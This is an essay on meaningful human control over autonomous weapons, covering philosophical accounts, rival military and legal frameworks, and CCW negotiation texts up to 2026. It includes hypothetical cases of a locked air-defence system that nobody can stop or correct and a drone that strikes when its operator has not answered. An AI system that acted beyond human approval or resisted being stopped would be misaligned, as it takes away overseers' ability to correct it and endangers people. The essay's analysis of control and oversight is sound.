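Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires only that the reasons a system follows belong to human beings. They think whose reasons count depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. A weapon that overrides its operator may still be under meaningful human control if it follows the relevant reasons of a commander, a designer or a legislator closely enough. Similarly, they want a driverless car to always obey traffic law and sometimes follow road users' unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's eccentric reading of the rules.

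Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses two cases to argue against Veluwenkamp's proposal that a system should track only good reasons. They show how hard it can be to decide which orders a system should refuse. In the first, a man tells his driverless car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, and it seems sensible for the car to refuse. In the second, a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to bet his child's college fund. Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse, even though the man's decision is terrible.

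One difference between the cases is that the car itself would crush the flowers, whereas the gambler would lose the money later through his own actions. A munition is more like the car because it does the harm itself. That is a good reason not to let an operator's or commander's wishes determine everything it does.

Lawmakers are another possible source of reasons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) find two ideals in the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, the opening chapter of the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The first is that individuals should keep control and moral responsibility when they act through complex technology. The second is that society should keep some control over how technology develops, so that technology does not simply determine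 how people live. This social ideal supports giving a legislature a say in what weapons may do. But a legislature answers to its own voters, and the people in a munition's search area usually live in another country.

The interests of the people a weapon might harm have to count, but the weapon cannot simply follow their wishes, because enemy soldiers whom it may lawfully attack do not want to die. The law of war protects civilians and surrendering soldiers whatever the attacker wants, and it binds both sides. This suggests letting the commander choose the aim of an attack, but only within limits that the law sets on behalf of everyone the attack might harm.

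Kozlovski describes a general rule for settling conflicts between reasons in driverless cars, based on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale. Under this rule, a nearer reason can never override a more distant one, so the car takes over from the driver to prevent a collision. The rule could go badly wrong in a weapon, because sparing the crew of one armoured carrier is a nearer reason than winning the war and so could never override it. The crew's surrender should prevail wherever it falls on the scale, because of the protection it gives them.

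Even perfect knowledge of the law and of everyone's interests may leave a choice open. Kozlovski discusses cases in which the reasons make neither option better but do not make the two equally good. His example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A commander might face a similar choice if she could halt an advance by attacking either a column or a fuel depot, with different risks to different people, and careful officers might decide it differently.

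A munition that tracked only good reasons would then lack guidance on which target to attack. Kozlovski argues that none of the three approaches he examines for applying the tracking condition deals with this, and he leaves a solution to later research. He mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people can create a new reason by committing themselves to an option. If the commander may create a reason this way, the munition should follow her choice, even though another lawful choice would have been just as defensible.

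### The commander with unlawful aims

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war, uses it in an unlawful attack anyway, and gains the military advantage she wanted. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control.

In their view, the attack meets the tracking condition as well as the tracing condition, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are the wrong ones, and to the features of the battlefield that matter for her goals. This matches how we judge other wrongdoers. A driver who deliberately runs someone over has control of her car, and it would be absurd to accept her wicked aims as evidence that she didn't.

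For this reason, they call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Control makes a weapon respond to human reasons, but it doesn't ensure that those reasons are good. They add in a footnote that control is no safeguard in itself against "evil human controllers".

This is hard to reconcile with a condition about moral reasons. They also argue that current weapons probably fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires. The same weapon would therefore fail the condition under a commander who wants to obey the law but pass under one who does not. The table shows how two readings of the condition apply to soldiers who surrender. The crude munition detects only a vehicle's outline and heat.

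| Weapon and commander | Follows her own reasons? | Follows good moral reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude munition; she wants to spare soldiers who surrender | No | No |
| Crude munition; she does not care whether they surrender | Yes | No |
| Munition that always spares them; she wants them dead | No | Yes |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept that the munition in the last row is under meaningful control, because it follows the reasons of the lawmakers who forbade such killing. They accept the munition in the middle row because it follows the commander's reasons. Only the commander in the first row, who wants to do the right thing, would then lack meaningful control.

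That result is less strange if control means being able to carry out one's intentions. A sledgehammer gives its user enough control to demolish a wall but not to repair a watch, and a careless goal is usually easier to achieve than a careful one. But people who demand meaningful human control also want protection from unreasonable risk, and the commander in the middle row doesn't protect the surrendering soldiers from it.

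Veluwenkamp's preferred view avoids the difficulty by having tracking concern only good reasons and tracing alone determine responsibility. On this view, the commander with unlawful aims is fully responsible for using a weapon that is not under meaningful human control. She cannot plead lack of control as an excuse, since she chose the weapon knowing what it would do. This is a less ordinary use of "control", however, because she gets exactly the result she intended.

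The choice would affect what a treaty forbids. If governments adopted the 2018 account, her attack would meet their requirement of meaningful human control, and only the law of war would prohibit it. The requirement would therefore have to supplement that law's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, not replace them.

### Does someone have to weigh each life?

Some critics would object to an autonomous munition even if it spared everyone it should. The Holy See, among others, holds that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine. Heyns argued that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each life lost. Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary unless someone has considered whether it is justified, and that a machine cannot do this.

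The argument is about how the decision to kill is made. Suppose two enemy soldiers die in equally lawful attacks, one because an officer judged that she had to kill him and the other because his shape and body heat matched a weapon's target profile. On this view, the second attack wrongs its victim in a way the first does not, because nobody treated him as someone whose death needed a justification.

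But an artillery shell can't consider the value of a life either, and the crew that fires it may know only a map reference. A frightened soldier who shoots at a movement in a doorway has no time to think about the life he is ending. If these killings respect human dignity, it is hard to see why a lawful strike by an autonomous munition would not.

Defenders can reply that the artillery officer does make a judgement. She decides that whoever is at that place should face the shell, and she could refuse. This is true, but the commander with the loitering munition also decides that the crews of armoured vehicles on a certain road should face attack. The commander's judgement is less specific about place and time, so the reply is a better argument for tighter limits on where and when the munition may search than for a ban.

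Another reply is that the hurried soldier can still be moved by what he sees. He may notice that the figure in the doorway is a child, or find that he cannot shoot. Heyns valued this chance to reconsider where circumstances allow it. Nobody can reconsider once the shell is fired, but a person has usually aimed it at a particular place shortly before. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, could make it routine to kill without any later chance of mercy.

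A third reply distinguishes weapons that classify people from those that don't. Unlike an artillery shell, a munition that targets people compares each person with a profile and kills those who match, which resembles judging who should die. This explains why many people find such a weapon more disturbing than artillery. It is less clear that it wrongs its victims more, since a civilian in a village would probably rather face a munition that can recognise civilians than an artillery barrage.

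Critics may also accept that much existing warfare violates dignity but deny that this excuses further violations. That position is consistent, but it condemns much existing warfare along with autonomous weapons. Abbink and colleagues describe the opposing concern that people may have a duty to use autonomous machines where these protect the interests at stake better than human operators do. A critic who puts dignity first has to say how many additional deaths she would accept to keep a human involved in the decision.

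Meeting the tracking condition may improve the munition's behaviour, but that cannot satisfy the dignity argument. If a person must weigh each life, it is not enough for a machine to always act as a wise person would, because no person has weighed the life in question. Engineers who wrote good rules about surrender were thinking of soldiers in general and never considered the man on the road.

The dignity argument and the tracking condition can be combined by counting dignity among the moral reasons that a weapon must track. If nobody may be killed until a person has considered their particular case, a weapon can respond to that reason only by waiting for a human decision, so it would no longer be autonomous when attacking people. Someone who rejects the dignity argument would leave dignity off the list, so the disagreement would remain, but it would now be about which reasons a weapon must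 track.

### Is it still control?

Suppose engineers build an air-defence system that fires at bombers and spares airliners more reliably than any crew, and adapts correctly when circumstances change. To prevent tampering, they lock it so nobody can switch it off, alter its rules or give it an order. The system seems to respond to every relevant moral reason, yet it would be odd to say that anyone controls it. Similarly, a surgeon may respond to every need of a patient under anaesthetic without the patient controlling anything.

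A critic can object that the tracking condition describes reliability and good values, which are worth having but are not control. Kozlovski gives this objection some support when he calls tracking a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to act on what people want or value. A machine might act that way even if nobody had power over it.

One reply relies on the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be highly responsive to reasons and still not be under meaningful human control, if its behaviour cannot be traced to some person's understanding. The locked system would therefore fail the tracing condition once nobody understood it.

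But the day after the engineers lock the system, they may understand it perfectly and accept full responsibility for it. They then satisfy the definition, although neither they nor anyone else can stop the system. If the condition also requires people to be able to prevent unwanted outcomes, the locked system fails it, but only because the condition now includes a power to intervene.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven reply that we may deliberately revise the concept. They think words such as "justice", "freedom" and "control" are partly indeterminate, and that people can make them precise in several ways without changing the subject, as long as the definitions serve the same function. Someone who defines justice by a new principle for assigning rights and duties is still talking about justice, but defining "just" as "hot" would change the subject.

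Their method has three stages. The first is to find out what a concept currently does for us. The second is to ask whether it ought to do that or something else. The third is to keep an existing definition, adapt one from another field or create a new one, whichever would serve best. Applying guidance control to weapons is an example of adapting a definition.

The case for revising the concept of causal control is that it serves its purpose badly, because people can have causal control without being suitable candidates for responsibility. The concept need not be defective in itself. *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual…* mentions the early emotivists, who thought our moral concepts were meaningless, but the concept of causal control does not have that fault.

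This answers the objection that philosophers may not change the meaning of an ordinary word, but it does not settle which revision to make. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven themselves warn that people can mistake a new phrase made from familiar words for an established idea applied in a new setting, when the idea itself is new. A minister who hears "control" will probably assume that somebody can stop the weapon. Anyone who uses the revised concept has to say so if it does not include that power.

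The result also depends on what control is for. If its purpose is only to identify someone who can fairly answer for an attack, the engineers of the locked system might qualify. If its purpose is also to keep people in charge of what their weapons do, as the social ideal in the handbook suggests, the system is not under meaningful human control, however well it behaves.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's main example supports this second function. They think a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes and lets him pursue his own interests, because the master could withdraw these privileges at any time. They recommend a similar notion of freedom for social media, whose owners have great power over users even when they do not use it. People living under the locked air-defence system are in a somewhat similar position. They are safe only because the system happens to behave well, and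 they could do nothing if it stopped doing so.

Those who insist on a power to intervene also have an argument that applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. Some choices belong to people because the reasons do not settle them. A country might reasonably decide to close its airspace or leave it open during peace talks, and its air defences should follow whichever it chooses. If making a decision can create a new reason, as Chang thinks, a system that nobody can instruct cannot respond to all the relevant reasons. The locked system would then fail the tracking condition after all, because meeting that condition would require people to be able to redirect it.

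The power to intervene can be part of what control means even if it does not last through every attack, provided that people keep it over the weapon's continued use. Calvert describes meaningful human control as something people can have "even when they are not in operational control". A submarine's crew cannot recall an unguided torpedo, but they chose its target a few minutes earlier, and their navy can refuse to fire another. Nobody could do anything comparable with the locked system.

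More power to intervene is not always better. Abbink and colleagues caution against overrating human control, since machines can be faster and more accurate than people and lack some of their weaknesses. *Too Much Control* (2022), a handbook chapter on war and healthcare, argues that too much control in war can hinder de-escalation. There is also the risk of a commander with unlawful aims, since anyone who can freely redirect a munition can also order it to attack people it would otherwise have avoided. An army could reduce this risk by letting commanders call off any strike but preventing them from disabling the munition's safeguard against attacking ambulances.

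## Rival accounts of when and where a human must decide

People can decide how a munition will behave years before it flies, when they order an attack, or in the last seconds before it strikes. UNIDIR's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reports that states have proposed keeping human control over weapons, their critical functions, attacks, the targeting process and the final decision to use force. Most states agree only that control should mean more than a chance to abort at the final moment.

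### A decision on each attack, close to the time

The strictest accounts require a person to decide on each attack shortly before it takes effect. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that every use of force that takes a human life requires an informed and considered human decision to take that particular life. He regards a human in the loop as necessary but not sufficient, since that person also needs training, information and time to deliberate, and must be accountable for the decision.

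Asaro thinks the law of war already implies this, because applying the law takes interpretation. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the ICRC's guidelines give three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, must cause that harm directly, and must be designed to help one side against the other. Someone who shoots at soldiers to defend himself against unlawful violence fails the last test, although he may look just like a fighter.

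Asaro would object even to a machine that applied such tests perfectly. He argues that an officer may pass on the authority to kill only to someone who can bear responsibility for it, which a machine cannot do. He compares this with a court, where people have a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. The comparison is imperfect because a tank crew has no chance to appeal before being fired on.

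The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, requires a human decision "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that people always remain involved because they build and program the weapons. O'Connell replies that someone who programmed a computer months or years earlier has no meaningful involvement in the killing. She also bases the right to kill on necessity, which depends on the circumstances. This supports a late decision, because a strike that was necessary at launch may not be necessary two hours later.

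O'Connell expects that computers may one day do what experienced battlefield lawyers do, but she doubts that anyone can program a conscience. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also oppose autonomous weapons, even if the weapons would follow the rules for attacks better than people do.

Heller (2023) objects that such critics have in mind an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps calm. Decades of psychological research show that bias, emotion and physical limits distort human decisions, especially in danger. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Asaro answers that a machine that identifies civilians better than people do should advise soldiers rather than replace them, and that remote operators are already spared much of the fear of combat. This is a good answer when there is time to consider the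 advice, but it would not have helped the passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, because the ship's crew rejected a correct identification.

It is also unclear how near "very near" is. In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), the US Air Force lawyer Adam Cook reports that the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, can search for up to two and a half hours beyond any operator's control. Cook would judge each weapon by time, geography and discernment rather than require a decision at the last moment.

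### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, starts from the psychology of the person who decides. People can reason quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. When they reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. They might think a man firing a rifle is hostile, when a glance around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. Sharkey therefore accepts only arrangements for human control that allow deliberate reasoning.

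| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person deliberates about each |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
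| 5 | A program selects and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 even though this rules out some weapons with a human in the loop. He relies on an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, who tested an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, people who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. The more recent experiments with Israeli personnel and West Point cadets suggest that soldiers do not always defer to the computer, so the evidence supports caution about level 3 more than a ban on it.

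He also cites the Patriot shootdowns as errors caused by a short time to veto. But the Tornado deaths resulted from a hurried approval, since the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves. The F-18 death resulted from a misunderstanding, since the officer gave an order without realising that it would fire a missile.

Sharkey ends with five conditions. Three are full awareness, time to deliberate and a quick means of aborting, which Crootof said would outlaw the catapult if required. The other two are that the commander must be able to notice and react to changes, and must take an active mental part in the attack. These conditions don't match the levels well, because an officer who studies a single proposed target for an hour, watches the area and can call off the missile would meet all five at level 3.

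### Control before launch

Mark Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, places the essential decision earlier. He argues that no rule in the law of war requires a weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians or to weigh proportionality. In his view, the law applies to the effects of a person's decision to attack, so people may use a weapon that makes these judgements poorly in places where it does not need to make them.

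NATO's process includes several checks for this purpose. Staff reject a weapon for a target if they judge that it cannot meet legal standards there. The commander sets stricter limits when he doubts that his chosen unit can comply, and the unit then repeats the whole assessment in more detail. Planners usually have lawyers, intelligence and time that an operator with four seconds to decide does not have.

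However, part of this process happens after planning. Roorda distinguishes a vehicle that staff have already examined, at a known place, from one that merely belongs to an approved type. If a vehicle of that type appears during an operation, NATO's doctrine requires staff to collect more information about it and an officer to approve the attack. The commander's loitering munition strikes such vehicles without either step, although the existing process relies partly on those steps to secure human control.

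Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply to Roorda that following a procedure does not ensure that commanders understand the weapon. Staff who trust an inaccurate manual can complete every step and still send a munition that attacks ambulances. Roorda could answer that assessing the weapon's abilities is one of the steps, so the staff did it badly. But requiring an assessment does not guarantee that it is right, especially for a new weapon with little history of use.

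The *Australian Army Journal* article *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* argues that human control arises naturally when commanders follow existing law. It accepts precautions taken during planning only if the planners' assumptions remain valid for as long as the weapon is deployed. For example, the commander's assumption that no civilians are near the road may be correct for the first ten minutes but wrong by the second hour.

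Ekelhof argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that analysis of human control should start from how armed forces actually choose targets. They do this in several phases, which need not be directly connected to firing a weapon. People who look for control only when a weapon is fired will therefore miss most of it. This account describes a modern air campaign better than the picture of one soldier deciding whether to shoot.

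Describing the practice accurately does not show that it is good enough. Staff reviewed the entry for the school in Minab several times, and each reviewer may have assumed that someone else had checked what the building was. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a similar Dutch view that control in the "wider loop" of planning is enough.

### From design to use

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the lawyer Lena Trabucco imagines an AI-enabled Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle. The drone predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and prompts its operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants.

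Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Developers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. She looks for human control at three stages:

- **Design and development**, when engineers decide how the system will behave, including in situations they did not expect.
- **Operational planning**, when commanders decide whether to use it in a particular environment, such as a city or the open sea.
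- **Tactical planning and engagement**, when operators supervise it.

Decisions at one stage affect what people can do at another. An operator told that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may respond differently from one told that there is a 5% chance it is not, though the two figures are equivalent.

Trabucco's example supports this approach well. Someone must have decided that the drone would treat silence as permission, and the opposite choice would have prevented the strike. But the drone would then have needed the operator's positive approval, which Trabucco says defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon. She also declines to say that control at all three stages amounts to meaningful human control. Investigators can use her account to work out where to look, but a government could not use it to decide whether the drone was acceptable.

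### Two lists of conditions

Horowitz and Scharre derive their account partly from how armed forces use weapons today. It has three requirements: people make informed decisions, they know enough to act lawfully, and the weapon is controllable and its operators trained. No one person needs to know everything, since each may rely on others and answer for their own part. This makes the account practical, but how demanding it is depends on how much information counts as enough. A commander who had to be certain that every strike would be lawful would need to know, for example, whether an ambulance was going to arrive. Horowitz and Scharre require only enough information for an informed decision, so she may take a reasonable risk. They leave open whether people should exercise control through the rules of engagement, the order for a particular attack or the weapon's design.

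Roff and Moyes ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, and timely action and intervention. They want engineers to design a weapon that fails safely and whose user can find out why it acts as it does. They also ask for accountability, because people who know they will face consequences have a reason to take care.

Like Trabucco, they want human control to start with the weapon's design. But they extend it to the period after an attack, when people answer for what happened, while she treats responsibility as separate from control. They also insist that control at other stages cannot replace a human legal judgement on each attack. They explain that predictability depends on how and where a weapon is used as well as on the machine. A munition that behaves predictably over an empty desert may surprise its user over farmland, and a larger area or a longer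 search makes surprises more likely. They concede that it may be difficult to say in detail how much of each requirement is enough.

### Three jobs for the human

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three roles for the human. As a fail-safe, the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As a bearer of accountability, the person can face criminal charges if an attack by the weapon is unlawful. As a moral agent, the person ensures that a human rather than a machine makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

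One person may do some of these jobs and not others. The supervisor with four seconds to veto an air-defence gun might stop it when it is obviously malfunctioning, but has no time to make a moral decision about each target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single level of control for all weapons. A rule lax enough for a ship's gun on the open sea would be dangerous for a munition that seeks out people in a town. They propose if-then rules instead. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part gives the required level of control, on a scale adapted from Sharkey's. At their level 4, a person supervises the weapon and can override it, but their definition does not include a short time limit, as Sharkey's does.

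One account makes the higher levels of control the default because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could allow exceptions for specific weapons and uses only by international agreement. This puts the burden of proof on those who want less control. But a weapon with a good record might remain forbidden because rival governments cannot agree on an exception, and the strength of the protection depends on which exceptions they do agree on.

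### The loitering munition under each account

The table applies each account, as well as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions, to the commander's loitering munition. Most of these writers did not discuss such a case, so the verdicts are inferences from their requirements.

| Account | Is it under meaningful control? | What would bring it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro; O'Connell | No | A person examines the vehicle it finds and decides whether to attack |
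| Sharkey | No; it is at level 4 at best | She chooses among the vehicles it finds, with a view of the area and time to deliberate |
| Roorda | Probably, if staff assessed its limits and the conditions properly | If they did not, a new assessment before launch |
| Ekelhof | The weapon alone cannot settle it | Someone in the targeting process takes on each missing task, such as watching the road |
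| Trabucco | Open, since she sets no threshold | Better decisions at any stage, such as a design that breaks off when in doubt |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably, if she knows its limits and her information stays good enough | An accurate manual, training, and newer reconnaissance or a shorter search |
| Roff and Moyes | Doubtful, because her information becomes outdated | A smaller area, a shorter search and a reliable way to intervene |
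| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No, by default | A person selects the target, or states agree on an exception for this use |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not if it ignores surrender or ambulances | It responds to them, or she learns of them in time, and someone understands its limits and accepts responsibility |

A shorter search over a smaller area would help under several accounts, because what the commander learned before launch would be more likely to stay true. Neither this change nor a system that recognised every ambulance would satisfy Asaro, who wants someone to consider the people in the vehicle.

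Nearly all these accounts add conditions to causal control. Asaro, O'Connell and Sharkey want a person to have the power to prevent the strike shortly before it happens, and to use that power thoughtfully. Roorda, Horowitz and Scharre accept the power to decide whether to launch, provided people use it with enough knowledge. Roff and Moyes add a chance to intervene, though a machine may be what intervenes. Amoroso and Tamburrini add the three jobs as conditions.

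Ekelhof and Trabucco instead divide causal control among many people. An engineer, a planner and an operator each affect the attack, though perhaps none of them could have directed all of it. Only Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace causal control, since neither of their conditions includes a power to start or stop anything. But the example of the locked air-defence system suggests there is a good case for restoring some of that power.

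### What a human decision costs

The time a human takes to decide is a problem for every account that requires a late human decision. In 2007 Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official quoted by O'Connell, said that a remotely controlled aircraft could not fight effectively in the air and that air combat would require a fully autonomous system. If he is right, a country that insists on human approval may lose pilots, aircraft and perhaps the war to one that does not.

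*Banning Autonomous Weapons*, by O'Connell, describes two attitudes to this problem. Some people think security depends on having the latest weapons, and would reinterpret or modify legal and ethical norms that prevent this. Others think security depends first on respect for legal principles that rest on morality and are not open to such changes. O'Connell's proposed ban fits the second attitude, but people must still apply a fixed principle in cases where following it leads to deaths.

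Missile defence is the clearest such case. If twenty missiles were forty seconds from a ship, an operator who had to approve each interception would have two seconds per missile, even if the interceptors needed no time to fly. Requiring approval would let most of the missiles through.

The strictest accounts leave room for some defensive weapons to act without a human decision. O'Connell limits her rule to offensive force, and Asaro says that states could debate whether a ban should exempt borderline cases such as defences against ballistic missiles. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that target objects rather than people. Because a missile has no crew, these exceptions are consistent with the demand that someone consider each life.

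But a system built to stop missiles can hit something else. The Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and two airmen died. The risk that a weapon will mistake people for its target therefore matters more than whether the weapon is defensive. That risk is much lower on a ship far from any air route than at a base next to a busy airport.

The argument from missile defence does not apply to every weapon that would be faster without a human. An armoured column on a country road will usually still be there a minute later, so the commander could look at a picture of the vehicle before the munition dives. The main drawback of requiring her approval is that the munition then depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the munition is useless, and the column may reach the town she is defending. She would have to weigh that danger against the chance that a munition that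 doesn't need her approval would hit an ambulance.

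## What governments have agreed to say about human control

Governments differ over how much speed they would give up so that a human can decide, and the CCW's consensus rule lets any member state block wording it dislikes. The member states have therefore spent years looking for a phrase they can all accept, and they have never agreed on "meaningful human control". The official alternatives differ in whether they require control or judgement, what the word "human" applies to, and who decides how much control or judgement is enough.

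### Why Washington prefers judgement

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each strike. The department relies instead on realistic testing, training and, for most autonomous weapons, reviews by senior officials before development and before the weapon enters service.

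The United States explained its choice of words in a paper for the CCW's expert group in August 2018. It argued that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon, and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. It also distinguished judgement about the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise almost no judgement if she only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends.

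Article 36 had used nearly the same example to argue that control must be meaningful, whereas American officials concluded that control is the wrong thing to ask for. They have a point, because this operator has plenty of causal control but acts without thinking. Yet judgement can also be inadequate without control. If the supervisor of an air-defence gun realises that an aircraft is an airliner one second after the gun has fired, her judgement is correct but too late to stop the shot.

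The word "appropriate" also lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgment is enough. The 2023 directive is more specific about the weapon's behaviour. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operators intend, or else break off or ask for further instructions. This resembles the tracking condition, but it requires the weapon to follow the motivating reasons of the people in charge. A weapon could therefore meet this requirement while carrying out a mistaken order to attack refugees. The directive addresses that danger separately by requiring the people who use the weapon to follow the law of war.

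### Combining judgement and control

In 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles that avoided choosing between the two words by referring to "human-machine interaction". This interaction could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and was meant to ensure lawful use. The phrase committed governments to very little, since pressing a button whenever a light comes on is also an interaction. They were firmer that responsibility must stay with human beings, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's further work alongside the law, in a passage reprinted by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

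By 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations whether the phrase acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American "appropriate", so governments can accept it even if they disagree about how often careful planning is enough.

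The phrase appears in the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group had provisionally agreed on the wording, though no part was final until the whole text was. Under the draft, people need this judgement and control to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Campaigners had also wanted human control to protect dignity and to ensure that someone could be held responsible for a death. The draft deals with responsibility in a separate part and does not mention dignity.

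The draft also addresses the issue that first divided Article 36 and the British government. Under the draft, a system counts as an autonomous weapon even if a person set the parameters of its targets, so a government cannot use that person's involvement to exempt the weapon from the rules.

### The measures in the December draft

States "should" ensure context-appropriate judgement and control through measures that include the five in the table. The table sorts them by what they contribute to causal power, tracking and tracing.

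| Measure | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Tracing, because someone has to consider the attack and answer for it; tracking, if her assessment can still change what happens |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control, with limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Tracking, because fewer unexpected things can happen; tracing, because users have to understand the weapon |
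| No significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention | Causal power; tracing, because what users know about the weapon stays true |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | Causal power, if a person does the deactivating |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Tracking |

The legal assessment must cover the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and attack targets, but the draft does not specify when a person must make it. An officer could therefore make this assessment at launch, when the ICRC thinks the law requires it, and nobody would have to assess the particular vehicle the munition later finds.

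The draft doesn't specify figures for the limits on time and area, so a limit could be a week over a province or ten minutes over one field. Whatever the limit, the people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, though they will usually be the ones who decide whether they can.

The rule on mission parameters explicitly covers machine learning during an operation, which partly addresses Matthias's worry about machines that keep changing after they leave the factory. A munition that learned in flight to attack a new kind of vehicle would presumably break the rule, though states could disagree about which changes are significant.

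The draft's provision on deactivation joins its options with "and/or", so a state could fit its munitions with a timer that destroys them after two hours and give the commander no way to recall them. Even causal control after launch is optional, although most people who hear "control" probably expect it.

None of the measures requires the weapon itself to recognise an ambulance or a surrender. The draft would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. An army could therefore use a crude munition if it chose the place and time well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept much of this, since they also let people, equipment and a restricted setting make up for a machine's limits, but restricting the area does little to protect soldiers who surrender inside it.

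Tracing receives the most attention. States should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, provide understandable interfaces, and take measures against automation bias. They should also ensure that the weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". These provisions would help the commander whose manual wrongly says that her munition recognises a red cross.

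The draft also reaffirms the legal principle that states and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about autonomous weapons. This principle cannot close every responsibility gap, because a commander who had every reason to trust a false manual may not be to blame for what happened to the ambulance.

### Where the word "human" belongs

The expert group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and the chair suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, contains a long argument about the order of these words.

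Israel supported the change. It had objected to the old phrase because people might read "human judgment and control" as a single concept that required human control throughout the weapon's operation. In its view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, through planning and through the decision to activate it.

The United Kingdom agreed for a different reason. Portugal had said that control must be inherently human, and British officials replied that human mechanisms are only part of what keeps an attack lawful. They thought human judgement in applying the law was critical. This position is reasonable, though limited. Software that stops a munition from entering a town is a control in the engineer's sense, and it works without human supervision.

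Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old word order but would accept the new one. Greece said the text still made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, strongly recommended linking "human" to both words.

The new word order is risky because a government could treat control and human judgement as separate requirements. It could use software to provide the control and a legal opinion written at headquarters to provide the human judgement, even if the lawyer had never learned what the software does. British officials themselves wanted the paragraph to explain how measures of control give effect to people's legal judgements. Bangladesh worried that human involvement might become "merely remote or procedural" if a sentence allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly".

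One proposed addition would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, which amounts to causal control. Singapore objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat may be only seconds away. The objection is strong for a ship under missile attack but weak for a munition that circles over a road for two hours, so a rule could have required the capacity wherever there is time to use it.

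The ICRC took a position between these. It agreed with several states that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but held that the law does require humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This is close to Article 36's original demand, which also concerned individual attacks. Under this view, a crew can lose contact with a torpedo and still have control over its effects.

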